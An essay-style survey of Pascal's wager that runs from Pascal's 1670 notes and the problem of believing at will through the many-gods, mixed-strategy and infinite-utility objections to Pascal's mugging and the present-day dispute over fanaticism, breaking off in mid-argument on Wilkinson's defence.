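# Pascal's Wager: Decisions with Infinite and Vast Stakes

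## Pascal's argument of 1670 and the problem of believing at will

Pascal's wager is an argument for committing oneself to God, found in the notes of the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662). Earlier thinkers such as Anselm, Aquinas and Descartes had tried to prove that God exists. Pascal held that reason cannot settle the question, and argued that a person should bet on God anyway, because the bet risks something finite and might win an eternity of happiness. This is a pragmatic reason for belief, which appeals to the benefits of believing rather than to evidence that the belief is true. Alan Hájek, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, thinks only Anselm's proof rivals it for fame in the philosophy of religion. The wager is also an early piece of decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, and many who write about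 it today care more about the decision theory than the religion.

The wager appears in Pascal's *Pensées* ("Thoughts"), a book he never finished. He left notes of various sizes pinned together, and they appeared in print in 1670, eight years after his death. The notes for the wager, under the heading "Infinite—nothing", cover both sides of two pieces of paper, with handwriting in all directions and many erasures and afterthoughts. Scholars still disagree about what some of the sentences mean.

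The basic idea was older than Pascal, who added the arithmetic. Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, quotes the Jesuit Antoine Sirmond, who wrote in 1637 that any sensible person would lose a day of pleasure rather than risk an eternity of happiness. A year later the English theologian William Chillingworth pointed out that any man would spend a penny on a small hope of a hundred thousand pounds, and asked why the hope of heaven should move him less.

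### The arithmetic of a bet

In 1654 Pascal exchanged letters with the mathematician Pierre de Fermat about how to divide the stakes when gamblers abandon a game. In an example from Pascal and Fermat's *Correspondence on the Problem of Points*, two players each stake 32 pistoles (gold coins), and the first to win three games takes all 64. They stop when one has won two games and the other has won one. Pascal reasons that if the leader won the next game he would take 64, and if he lost it the score would be level and each man would take back his 32. So the leader is sure of 32 pistoles and has an even chance of winning the other 32. He should therefore take the sure 32 and half of the rest, which makes 48, and leave 16 to his opponent.

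Pascal then works backwards. At two games to nil, the leader would have 64 after a win and 48 after a loss, so his share is 56. At one game to nil, his share is 44, halfway between 56 and 32.

Decision theorists now do the same thing with utility, a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. To find an act's expected utility, they multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson give the example of a bet on a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected utility of 0. The standard rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so this person should take the bet, despite the 50% chance of losing a dollar.

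That rule does not require a real coin, which the philosopher Ian Hacking regards as the important step. In *The great decision (1658?)*, a chapter of his 1975 book on the history of probability, he credits the wager with showing that reasoning about games of chance also works where there is no game.

### Three arguments in one fragment

Pascal starts from two possibilities, "God is, or He is not", and admits that "Reason can decide nothing here." An imagined opponent concludes that the sensible course is not to bet at all. Pascal replies, "you must wager. It is not optional." He seems to mean that someone who leaves the question open still has to live one way or the other, and that not living toward God already counts as a bet against him.

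Pascal's notes then mix several lines of reasoning. Hacking separated them into three in a 1972 paper, *The Logic of Pascal's Wager*, and later surveys use the same division.

Pascal first argues that betting on God dominates betting against him, meaning that it does at least as well however things turn out and better in at least one case. He writes, "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If God exists, the person who bet on him gains everything and the person who bet against him ends in misery. If God does not exist, neither has gained or lost anything. The argument therefore does not require an estimate of how likely God is to exist.

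Hacking considers this argument valid, along with the other two. Hájek is less sure, because a person who gives God's existence a probability of exactly zero has no reason to care what would happen if God existed. Pascal's imagined opponent raises a different objection: "I may perhaps wager too much." If there is no God, the believer has given up worldly pleasures for nothing and has also been wrong, so he ends up worse off than the nonbeliever. Dominance fails if the believer has anything to lose, and Pascal himself goes on to discuss what the believer stakes.

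He therefore has to weigh the possible loss against the possible gain, which requires probabilities. His next argument assumes even odds, as in a coin toss, and measures the stake and the prize in lives. A player who stakes his one life for an even chance at two has an expected return of one life, exactly what he staked, so he might play or might not. With three lives on offer, the expected return is one and a half, and a player who must bet one way or the other would be foolish to refuse. But the actual prize is an eternity of life and happiness, so the case for betting is far stronger.

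Hacking called the assumption of even odds "a monstrous premiss". Pascal's only apparent support for it is that reason can decide nothing here, but ignorance is a poor basis for assigning probabilities. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, and nobody infers from this that it has an even chance of winning. The philosopher Thomas Morris imagines an agnostic for whom the evidence does balance, but many of Pascal's readers are not in that position, so the argument does not apply to them.

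Pascal's final move makes the odds irrelevant. It is enough, he writes, that there be "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of loss". Take a reader who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that God exists. If the prize were some finite number of lives, it would have to exceed a thousand before it was worth staking one. An infinite prize clears that bar, and would clear it at one chance in a billion too. This is the argument that people usually mean by "Pascal's wager". In the modern version p is the probability that God exists, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite numbers whose size does not matter:

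| | God exists (probability p) | God does not exist (probability 1 − p) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | finite |

The expected utility of the top row is p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞ for every p above zero. The expected utility of the bottom row is p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, which is finite. So anyone who assigns a positive probability to God's existence and follows the rule of maximizing expected utility should wager for God.

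The entry f₂ stands for the unbeliever's fate if God exists. Some readers set it to minus infinity, to represent damnation. Hájek and Jackson doubt that this is what Pascal meant, since Pascal writes that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. The conclusion is the same either way. Jackson notes in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity* that the argument needs only one of the two, heaven or hell, to be infinite.

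The infinity sign and the table are modern, but the central rule is in Pascal's notes. He writes that in gambling the certain stake and the uncertain gain are in the same proportion as the chances of gain and loss. Let s be the stake, W the total the winner collects and P the chance of winning. Then s/(W − s) = P/(1 − P), which simplifies to s = P × W, the formula for expected value. Hájek gives this derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*. It also fits the letters of 1654, where the leader in the unfinished game has three chances in four of winning and the stakes are divided 48 to 16, or three to one.

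Pascal uses the rule to rebut the objection that, because the stake is certain and the prize is not, the infinite distance between certainty and uncertainty might cancel the infinite prize. He replies that every gambler gives up something certain for something uncertain, without being unreasonable. The distance between the two is only the ratio of the chances, which is finite.

Someone who accepts the rule can still resist the argument in two ways. They can assign God's existence a probability of zero, perhaps because they think the idea of God is contradictory, and zero times infinity is by convention zero. Or they can reject the table, because it includes only one God and treats infinity as a number that can be multiplied like any other.

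At the end of the fragment, Pascal promises that the convert will be faithful, honest, humble, grateful and generous, will give up only the "poisonous pleasures" of glory and luxury, and "will thereby gain in this life". If so, the believer comes out ahead whether or not God exists, and all this calculation is unnecessary. This is a stronger form of the earlier dominance argument. It needs neither infinite rewards nor any probability, so it would work even on a convinced atheist. But it depends on a factual claim about how well religious people live. Paul Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, raises the cases of the happy hedonist and the miserable puritan, and Pascal's notes contain no answer to them beyond his assurance.

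### "I am so made that I cannot believe"

Just before that promise, the imagined opponent concedes the argument but says it has not helped him. He protests that his hands are tied, because he has to bet and yet is "so made that [he] cannot believe". He asks what Pascal would have him do.

Most philosophers would grant his point about himself. In *Doxastic Voluntarism*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate over whether people can choose their beliefs, Boespflug and Jackson (2024) describe direct control as the ability to bring something about "just like that", the way most people can picture a pine tree. Belief does not seem to work this way. Someone offered $1,000 to believe that the sky is green may want the money very much, but he will go on believing that it is blue. Boespflug and Jackson add that almost no contemporary author thinks that all beliefs are voluntary.

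Pascal does not claim that people can believe at will. He tells the unbeliever to stop looking for more proofs and to work on his passions, which stand in the way of belief. The man should do what others once in his position did, which was to act as if they believed, take holy water and have masses said. Pascal says that "even this will naturally make you believe".

Pascal's advice depends on the difference between choosing a belief and choosing acts that tend to cause it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saka compares this to going to school. Nobody gets there merely by deciding to be there, but one can wake up on time, get dressed and start walking, and with luck one arrives. Likewise, a person can choose to join a religious community, read one side of the argument and pray every morning. "Wagering for God" in this sense means making a lasting commitment to a way of life meant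 to produce belief, whether or not one believes yet. Hájek remarks that Pascal would hardly expect an infinite reward for someone who wagered only on the last Thursday of each month.

The method might fail. A man could attend mass for forty years and die unconvinced. A follower of Pascal might say that God would reward the honest attempt, but the calculation holds without that assumption. Suppose that only one person in ten who tries the method ends up believing. The chance of salvation falls from p to p/10, but the expected reward is still infinite, because any positive probability times infinity is infinity. If the reward were very large but finite, the failure rate would matter a good deal. An agnostic also has some reason to expect the method to work better if God exists, since prayer may then put a person in touch with him. If God does not exist, little is lost when the method fails.

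Franklin thinks that even this reading overstates the role of habit. Pascal was a Jansenist, an adherent of a strict Catholic movement, and he held that faith is an undeserved gift of God, so a person can at most clear away obstacles to grace. Franklin concludes that Pascal recommends only actions, and not as a slow way of deceiving oneself into belief. This fits Pascal's theology but is harder to reconcile with his sentence about masses "naturally" producing belief, though he might have revised that sentence. On either reading, the objection that nobody can believe at will fails because Pascal never asks anyone to do that.

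Pascal adds that the practice will "deaden your acuteness". The French, *vous abêtira*, is cruder and means something like "will make you a beast". The opponent replies that he fears exactly this, and Pascal only asks him what he has to lose.

### Believing beyond the evidence

One possible answer is his intellectual honesty. The mathematician William Kingdon Clifford gave the classic statement of this view in an 1877 essay. The essay's title gave the debate its name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*. Clifford held that everyone is always obliged to have sufficient evidence for every belief. In his best-known example, a shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. The shipowner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but Clifford blames him anyway because he reached that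 belief by stifling his doubts instead of inspecting the ship.

This is awkward for Pascal, because the shipowner used a method very like his. The shipowner managed his own thoughts until he came to believe, rather than choosing his belief directly. Pascal can answer the objection that we cannot believe at will by recommending acts that cause belief, but this does not answer Clifford.

A better reply is to ask why believing without evidence is wrong. Clifford's answer was largely that it does harm, because people who believe too easily make their whole society credulous. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober, who reject the wager on other grounds, pointed out in *Betting Against Pascal's Wager* (1994) that this is itself a prudential argument, since it rests on the harm careless belief does. If harms count, benefits must count too, and Pascal's wager offers an infinite one. Clifford also holds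 that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had come safely home, which suggests that he thought the dishonesty wrong in itself as well. But he gives little argument for this to a reader who does not already agree.

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). James argued that a thinker has two aims, to gain truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford cares too much about the second. A person who suspends judgment until the evidence is in avoids error but risks missing an important truth. James therefore allowed people to believe without sufficient evidence when the evidence cannot decide the question, the choice is forced and momentous, and both answers are "live", meaning that the person could really imagine holding either. Pascal needs a broader licence than this, because James's conditions cover someone who wavers between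 faith and doubt, but not someone who finds religious belief incredible and is attracted by the infinite reward.

James disliked the wager. He thought faith adopted after "such a mechanical calculation" would lack the soul of real faith, and joked that if he were God he would enjoy "cutting off believers of this pattern from their infinite reward". The joke contains a serious objection. If God does not reward people who believe for the sake of the reward, the table is wrong to assign them an infinite payoff. Franklin dismisses complaints about the wager's tone by replying that a person's motives have no bearing on whether an argument is valid, but this does not answer James's objection, because he is questioning a payoff in the table.

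Jackson (2023), in *Faithfully Taking Pascal's Wager*, replies to both James and the worry about believing at will. She distinguishes a doxastic wager, which aims at belief, from an acceptance wager, which consists in living as if God exists. For Jackson, taking the wager means committing to God largely for reasons other than evidence, and these need not be greed or fear of hell. Someone might commit because they think a good creator, if there is one, would be supremely worth knowing.

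Jackson argues that such a person already has faith. To have faith that a team will win, a fan must want it to win, think it has a decent chance, stay loyal through some bad news and have some commitment to the team. The wagerer meets the same four conditions with respect to God, and in Jackson's view none of them requires outright belief. If faith is what God asks for, nobody has to force himself to believe anything. Jackson allows that a wagerer who gives God's existence only, say, one chance in a hundred may be unable to have faith, and offers hope as a substitute, since people can hope for nearly anything they want and have not ruled out. Someone can still hope for a dry picnic when the chance of rain is 95%.

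This answers James's objection about motives, because at least some wagerers are not mercenary. No definition of faith can settle whether God would reward hope as generously as belief. Clifford would also object to the way Jackson's wagerer stays loyal despite contrary evidence. The wagerer does so partly because the commitment never rested on evidence, which is close to what Clifford condemned in the shipowner.

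Jackson answers this objection more directly in *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager* (2023). Permissivism is the view that the same body of evidence can allow more than one rational attitude. If the evidence about God does so, a person whose practical reasons lead him to believe breaks no rule of evidence. In *An Epistemic Version of Pascal's Wager*, Jackson also tries to answer Clifford on epistemic grounds alone, arguing that even someone who cares only about knowledge has a reason to believe, since the reward might include unlimited time to question an omniscient being. The permissivist defence looks like the stronger of the two, but it narrows the range of odds the wager covers. Pascal meant his calculation to work at any odds, and it is hard to see how evidence that makes God's existence a one-in-a-billion chance could also permit belief in him.

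Clifford's objection still holds in roughly that case. A person whose evidence points firmly against God, and who tries to lose sight of it, is doing what the shipowner did, and his only defense is the size of the prize. The acceptance wager is much harder to fault. People who insure houses they do not expect to burn down are not being dishonest, because they can act on a small chance without mistaking it for a large one. Likewise, someone who goes to mass while staying candid with himself about the odds does nothing that Clifford's rule forbids. If Pascal is right about habit, though, going to mass may soon change how he judges the odds.

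## Rival gods and infinite utility, from Diderot in 1746 to the present

Pascal's table has one column for God and one for no God, and by God he meant the God of the Catholic Church. In 1746 the French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way." Philosophers now call this the many-gods objection. It holds that the wager supports any religion that promises an infinite reward, so it gives no reason to choose one of them over another.

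The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several later versions. J. L. Mackie wrote in 1982 that the one church that can save people might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. James Cargile had already shown in 1966 that the list need not stop at religions people practice, since for every real number one can imagine a god who prefers contemplating that number to doing anything else. In 1983 Michael Martin added a "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

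Not all of these gods threaten the wager. A rival who offers only a finite reward, as Kali and Odin perhaps do, loses to one who offers an infinite reward. The rivals must also disagree about who is saved, because if they all rewarded any sincere worshipper, it would not matter which one a person picked. Mougin and Sober suggested that the reward could also come without a god, if some undiscovered law of nature gave atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, defend a version of the wager but accept that this possibility deserves a probability above zero.

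Suppose that someone gives god A a probability of 0.10 and god B a probability of 0.01, and that each god offers infinite happiness to his own followers only:

| | A exists (0.10) | B exists (0.01) | Neither exists (0.89) | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wager for A | ∞ | finite | finite | ∞ |
| Wager for B | finite | ∞ | finite | ∞ |
| Wager for neither | finite | finite | finite | finite |

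A is ten times as likely as B, but 0.10 × ∞ and 0.01 × ∞ are both ∞, so the two wagers tie. The table still counts against atheism, and Jeff Jordan has argued on these grounds that a person should pick some god rather than none. But if there is also a god C, with a probability of 0.001, who sends every believer to infinite torment, the expected utility of wagering for A becomes (0.10 × ∞) + (0.001 × −∞), or ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. It can't be set to zero, because subtracting ∞ from both sides of ∞ + 1 = ∞ would then give 1 = 0. Wagering for A therefore has no defined expected utility, and the rule cannot compare it with atheism or anything else.

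### Choosing among the gods

George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when several options have infinite expectations, a person should choose the one that makes the reward most probable. This rule favors A over B, and it is hard to disagree with. Jackson and Rogers imagine a choice between two equally happy heavens, one reached with probability 0.999999 and the other with probability 0.000001, with annihilation as the alternative. Anyone would choose the first. But Schlesinger's rule does not cover god C, because the expectations are then undefined rather than infinite. Roy Sorensen also called the rule ad hoc. Maximizing expected utility follows from general principles about preference, while Schlesinger simply adds his rule to them.

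Other defenders try to reduce the number of gods. Jordan would dismiss the outlandish ones because no tradition backs them. This rules out Cargile's gods but not the god of Diderot's imam. Franklin argues that Pascal was addressing men of the world in the Paris of 1660, who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Saka replies that these men knew about Judaism, Islam, several kinds of Protestantism and the pagan religions of Greece, Rome and the Americas, and could easily have thought of more. Saka seems to be right about the history, and even if he were wrong, Franklin's argument would not help a modern reader who takes Islam seriously.

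William Lycan and Schlesinger appeal to simplicity instead. When many scientific theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. Lycan and Schlesinger think the simplest god is an absolutely perfect one, because perfection implies all the other traditional attributes, whereas a lesser god leaves questions about his nature open. This argument may count against Odin, but it gives much less reason to prefer Christianity to Judaism or Islam, whose followers also believe in a perfect God.

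Tradition and simplicity also only lower a rival god's probability, and an infinite reward has the same expected value at any probability above zero. To break the tie, the defender has to give every rival a probability of exactly zero or adopt something like Schlesinger's rule. Under that rule, the choice of religion depends on the evidence for each.

### Tossing a coin for God

Suppose now that Pascal is right about the table and there is only one God to consider. Antony Duff argued in 1986 that the conclusion still does not follow, and Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed the point at length. Their objection concerns mixed strategies, in which a person lets a chance device decide what to do. For example, someone might toss a fair coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. The expected utility of this plan is

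(½ × ∞) + (½ × a finite number) = ∞,

which is the same as that of wagering for God outright. A lottery with a million tickets does just as well. If the person wagers for God only when ticket number one wins, the expected utility is (1/1,000,000 × ∞) plus something finite, which is again ∞.

Even without a chance device, someone who ignores Pascal and goes out for a beer might still wager for God one day, and any positive chance of that gives going out for a beer infinite expected utility. According to Hájek, the same is true of someone who worships the devil to avoid God. Every act therefore ties for the highest expected utility, so the rule to maximize expected utility no longer excludes anything.

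The problem also affects people who reject the wager. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a billion that Pascal's table is correct still has to multiply that chance by infinity, so all their options tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this "Pascal's Revenge".

Bradley Monton replied in 2011 that tossing a coin does not let a person avoid wagering for God. If the coin lands tails, the person has the same reason to toss again, and someone who keeps tossing will get heads eventually. Robertson replied in 2012 that not every such strategy is sure to end in wagering for God, because the person could change the die each time. Suppose the person rolls a 4-sided die, then a 9-sided die, then a 16-sided die and so on, wagering for God only on rolling a 1. The chance of never rolling a 1 is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which approaches one half. Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered with uncountably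 many rolls, which they admit nobody could carry out. Hájek's own, simpler reply is that after tails the person may still end up wagering for God some other way, so the expected utility is still infinite and there is no need to toss again.

Nobody in this debate thinks tossing a coin is as good as wagering outright. Schlesinger's rule would favor wagering outright, but Pascal never states that rule, and Hájek concludes that the argument as it stands is invalid. Jackson and Rogers call the problem structural rather than substantive, meaning that the fault lies in how ∞ represents the value of heaven.

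### The continuity axiom

Standard decision theory does not allow infinite utilities. Its rule of maximizing expected utility rests on a theorem that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, there is a utility function whose expected values match those preferences. One of the axioms is continuity, which requires that if a person prefers C to B and B to A, there is some probability p at which a gamble giving C with probability p, and A otherwise, is exactly as good as B.

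Hájek and Jackson picture a dial that controls the probability of C in a gamble between C and A. Let C be salvation, B one dollar and A nothing. The gamble is better than the dollar at every setting above zero and worse at zero. No setting makes the two equal, so the axiom fails.

Other principles fail too. *Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) compares three coin tosses that all pay ∞ on heads. On tails, the first pays 10,000, the second pays nothing and the third costs 10,000. The first is plainly the best and the third the worst, but all three have an expected utility of ∞.

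Edward McClennen concluded that Pascal's premises undermine each other, because the infinite reward violates continuity, an axiom that supports the rule of maximizing expected utility. A defender can deny that rationality requires continuity, since a person who would not trade any chance of heaven for a dollar may be unusual but is not obviously confused. The defender then needs another justification for maximizing expected utility.

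### Four repairs

Hájek sets two requirements for a repaired wager and offers four versions that meet both. First, the value of salvation must override every other value in the decision table, so that the exact probability of God's existence does not matter. Second, a lower chance of wagering for God must mean a lower expected utility, so that tossing a coin to decide is worse than wagering for God outright.

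The first uses the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway devised. They include an infinite number ω, larger than every whole number, along with ω + 1, ω/2, ω² and the infinitesimal 1/ω, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The ordinary rules of arithmetic apply to all of them, so if salvation is worth ω, a 50% chance of it is worth ω/2, which is still infinite but less than ω.

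This version has a gap for someone who gives God's existence a probability of 1/ω, because the infinite reward then contributes only 1/ω × ω = 1 unit of expected utility. If unbelief makes a godless life better by more than one unit, that person should not wager. Such a probability might be reasonable for someone who spreads belief evenly over infinitely many possible gods. Pascal seems to exclude it when he requires "a finite number of chances of loss".

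Another version splits utility into an earthly part and a heavenly part. Any heavenly gain, however small, outweighs any earthly gain, much as the first letter of a word outranks the second in a dictionary. Salvation has a heavenly value of 1, so wagering for God scores p, the coin toss scores p/2 and wagering against God scores 0. Wagering for God therefore scores highest even if p is infinitesimal.

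Hájek also considers the long-run average, which is the limit of total utility divided by elapsed time. An eternity at one unit a day averages 1, while an earthly life followed by nothing averages 0, however pleasant it was. The scores are again p, p/2 and 0.

The last repair gives up infinity. The people who assign God a positive, non-infinitesimal probability are finite in number, so one of them has the lowest probability, and the reward only has to be large enough for that person. Suppose the lowest is one in a million, wagering costs one unit if there is no God, and an unbeliever gets nothing if there is one. The reward f must then satisfy

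f × 0.000001 > 1 × 0.999999,

so f must exceed 999,999 units. This version respects continuity, and the coin toss loses because it halves the advantage. But a more skeptical reader would need a larger reward, and nothing in the argument shows that heaven is large enough for everyone.

### Is salvation still the best possible thing?

Hájek thinks that all four repairs also conflict with Pascal's view that nothing could be better than salvation. Pascal writes that adding one to infinity changes nothing, and that whoever wins the bet gains all. But each repair allows a better reward. If salvation is worth ω, then ω + 1 is more, and ω² exceeds ω as vastly as ω exceeds 1. A finite reward could be larger, a long-run average could be 2 instead of 1, and a third kind of value could outrank the heavenly one.

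Hájek poses a dilemma for the wager. If salvation has infinite utility, nothing can be better, but a 50% chance of it is just as good, so the argument is invalid. If a 50% chance is worth less, the argument is valid, but salvation is no longer the best possible thing. Even if humans can only enjoy so much, Hájek argues, God could have given them a greater capacity for enjoyment.

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, tries to escape by measuring outcomes only against each other. In ordinary cases, the utility of A relative to B, with a fallback Z that is no better than either, is

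U(A, B; Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)].

For infinite cases, Bartha defines the ratio through preferences. U(A, B; Z) is infinite if a person would give up B for a gamble that offers any chance of A, however small, and otherwise gives Z. The person then maximizes expected utility relative to the best outcome. Relative to salvation, every earthly outcome has utility 0 and salvation itself has utility 1, so wagering has expected utility p and the coin toss has p/2. Bartha's theory keeps all the standard axioms except continuity.

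The method also ranks rival gods. In the earlier example, A scores 0.10, B scores 0.01 and atheism scores 0. The method can also include hell if damnation is the fallback. Suppose A and B each damn everyone but their own followers, and that nobody would risk hell to exchange an ordinary life for heaven. Heaven and ordinary life then both score 1, and hell scores 0. Wagering for A scores 0.10 + 0.89 = 0.99, wagering for B scores 0.90 and atheism scores 0.89. If B becomes merciful and damns no one, A's score rises to 1 and A wins however improbable he is. Bartha notes that merciful gods are thus at a disadvantage.

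Bartha never gives salvation a number of its own, so there is no larger number to compare it with, and one can consistently hold that nothing is better. This answers the dilemma, but the infinite ratio describes someone who already prefers any chance of heaven to any earthly good. Bartha acknowledges that the argument has no force for people without that preference, so it cannot persuade them to wager.

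Jackson and Rogers are willing to give up the claim that salvation is the best possible thing. They regard the dilemma as a problem for Pascal's theology, and find that claim far less obvious than the claim that a likely heaven is better than an unlikely one. They assume that people can enjoy only a finite amount at any moment, and compare rewards over longer and longer periods. If one reward gives one unit of happiness a day and another gives a hundred, the ratio of their totals is 1:100 however long both last.

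Their invented example is Peter, who gives atheism a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest among seven religious or philosophical views. Atheism comes out ahead over one year. As the period grows, its rewards become negligible and Islam wins, although Peter gives it a probability of only 0.03. Mormonism and Hinduism have the same probability and equally good heavens, but the Islamic hell is twice as painful in Peter's table, so the threat of punishment decides the outcome, as it does with Bartha's harsh god.

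Chen and Rubio defend the surreal version. They prove that an expected-utility theorem holds for surreal utilities if the probabilities in the continuity axiom can be surreal too. If a dollar is worth one unit and salvation is worth ω, then a 1/ω chance of salvation is exactly as good as a dollar. They reply to Hájek that utilities only represent an order of preference. One could assign ω to an apple and ω² to salvation without changing anyone's preferences, so the existence of a larger number does not show that a better reward is possible.

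Chen and Rubio then consider an example with rival gods, in which Zeus saves only his followers, Athena saves everyone, and Apollo saves atheists and damns everyone else. If the probabilities are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god, following Zeus is worth about 0.7ω and atheism about −0.1ω. If they are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, in the same order, atheism is worth about 0.3ω and following Zeus only 0.1ω. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager is coherent but that we still have to weigh the evidence, since the right bet depends on how likely each god is.

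That holds when the heavens are of comparable size. Chen and Rubio also describe a case where Apollo's heaven is infinitely better than Zeus's. Atheism then wins even if Zeus is five times as likely as Apollo, because Zeus's heaven loses to an infinitely greater reward, just as earthly pleasures lost to the heaven of Pascal's God. Bartha would let a person refuse this bet. Someone assured of an ordinary heaven might not risk it for a slim chance of a better one if losing meant an ordinary earthly life, and for that person the probabilities would still decide the choice. Bartha considers this attitude prudent but does not claim that rationality requires it.

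## From infinite rewards to vast finite ones: the dispute over fanaticism, 2007 to 2026

A finite reward can cause the same trouble as an infinite one if it is large enough. In 2007 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill an astronomical number of people by magic if he does not get it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the idea into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal and asks for his wallet. In return he offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man will keep his word, so the offer is worth

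10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100

happy days in expectation. The wallet is worth about one, so Pascal hands it over.

This is Pascal's mugging. Every number in it is finite, so Hájek's repairs don't apply. Pascal could insist that the mugger is even less likely to keep his promise, but Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that the mugger can then raise his offer. Raising it works unless Pascal's trust falls as fast as the promise grows. A promise of ten times as many days may be a little less believable, but it is hard to see why it should always be ten times less believable.

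Pascal might also reply that he has no use for a quadrillion days. That reply is less convincing when the days belong to other people, so the problem matters a great deal to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many of its members add up value across all lives, so that saving two people is twice as good as saving one, however many are already safe. Some also accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do now. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, cites Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilization could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, then lowering the risk of human extinction by one part in 10³⁰ is worth 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻³⁰ = 10²⁰ lives in expectation, more than any ordinary charity could save.

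Bostrom also pointed out that if the universe already contains infinitely many happy lives, saving one more leaves the total unchanged, since ∞ + 1 = ∞. A person who simply adds up value would therefore be indifferent to most good deeds in an infinite world. But any chance of an infinite gain outranks every finite good, as in Pascal's table, so in a finite world the same person would give up everything else to pursue infinite value. Bostrom called this second problem fanaticism.

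### Fifty thousand trades

Philosophers now also use "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure finite good and any probability above zero, some finite prize at that probability is better. This follows from maximizing expected value if value has no upper limit, because a prize worth V at probability ε is better than a sure good worth v whenever V is greater than v/ε.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 choosing between two charities. The first will certainly save a person from dying of malaria. The second studies how to run minds on an exotic form of matter in the far future, and has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of creating an enormous number of blissful lives. If that number is large enough, a fanatic will fund the research rather than save the person with malaria.

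Most people find this absurd, but the alternatives are not much better. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent.

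| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | about 2 in 10²² |

Each trade looks favorable, but a person who accepts them all will almost certainly die that night. There are three ways to respond. The first is to accept that the final ticket is better than the sure year, which is fanaticism, or what Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness". The second is timidity, which means refusing some trade to avoid a tiny increase in risk, however much the devil increases the reward. The third is to deny transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

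Whatever the particular numbers, a finite number of trades will lead from certainty to any probability above zero, as long as some increase in the reward can always make up for a slight drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think readers can fairly take their paradox as evidence against it.

### Wilkinson's defense

Wilkinson uses a similar chain of trades, but concedes that an opponent might stop trading. In the rest of the defense, Wilkinson tries to show that stopping leads to worse problems.

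Suppose an opponent of fanaticism prefers saving a million lives for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. The same person might still prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of saving some huge number N to saving one life for certain. Multiplying the numbers of lives in this second choice by a million gives a choice between a million lives for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a million times N. The preference then flips, although the odds and the ratio of the prizes are the same.

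The opponent could avoid the flip by preferring even the smallest sure good to any one-in-a-billion prize. But then, at some point between one in a billion and certainty, an imperceptible difference in probability must outweigh any difference in the prize. Near that point, a chance of saving a trillion lives is no better than a very slightly higher chance of curing one headache.

The flip seems easier to accept than this jump. People are often more cautious when more is at stake. Wilkinson replies that this makes sense for money, since an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, but not for lives, since each additional life is worth as much as the last. An opponent could still insist that caution about lives is reasonable even if their value doesn't diminish in this way.

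Wilkinson's last argument is based on an old objection to the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether having a child is good depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because they count toward the average. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism have a similar problem.

The argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Hardly anyone thinks it rational to choose the dominated option. Neither saving one life for certain nor a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number dominates the other. But someone who cares about the total value of the world must also count everything else in it, including life in ancient Egypt, and may be very uncertain how much value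 that adds.

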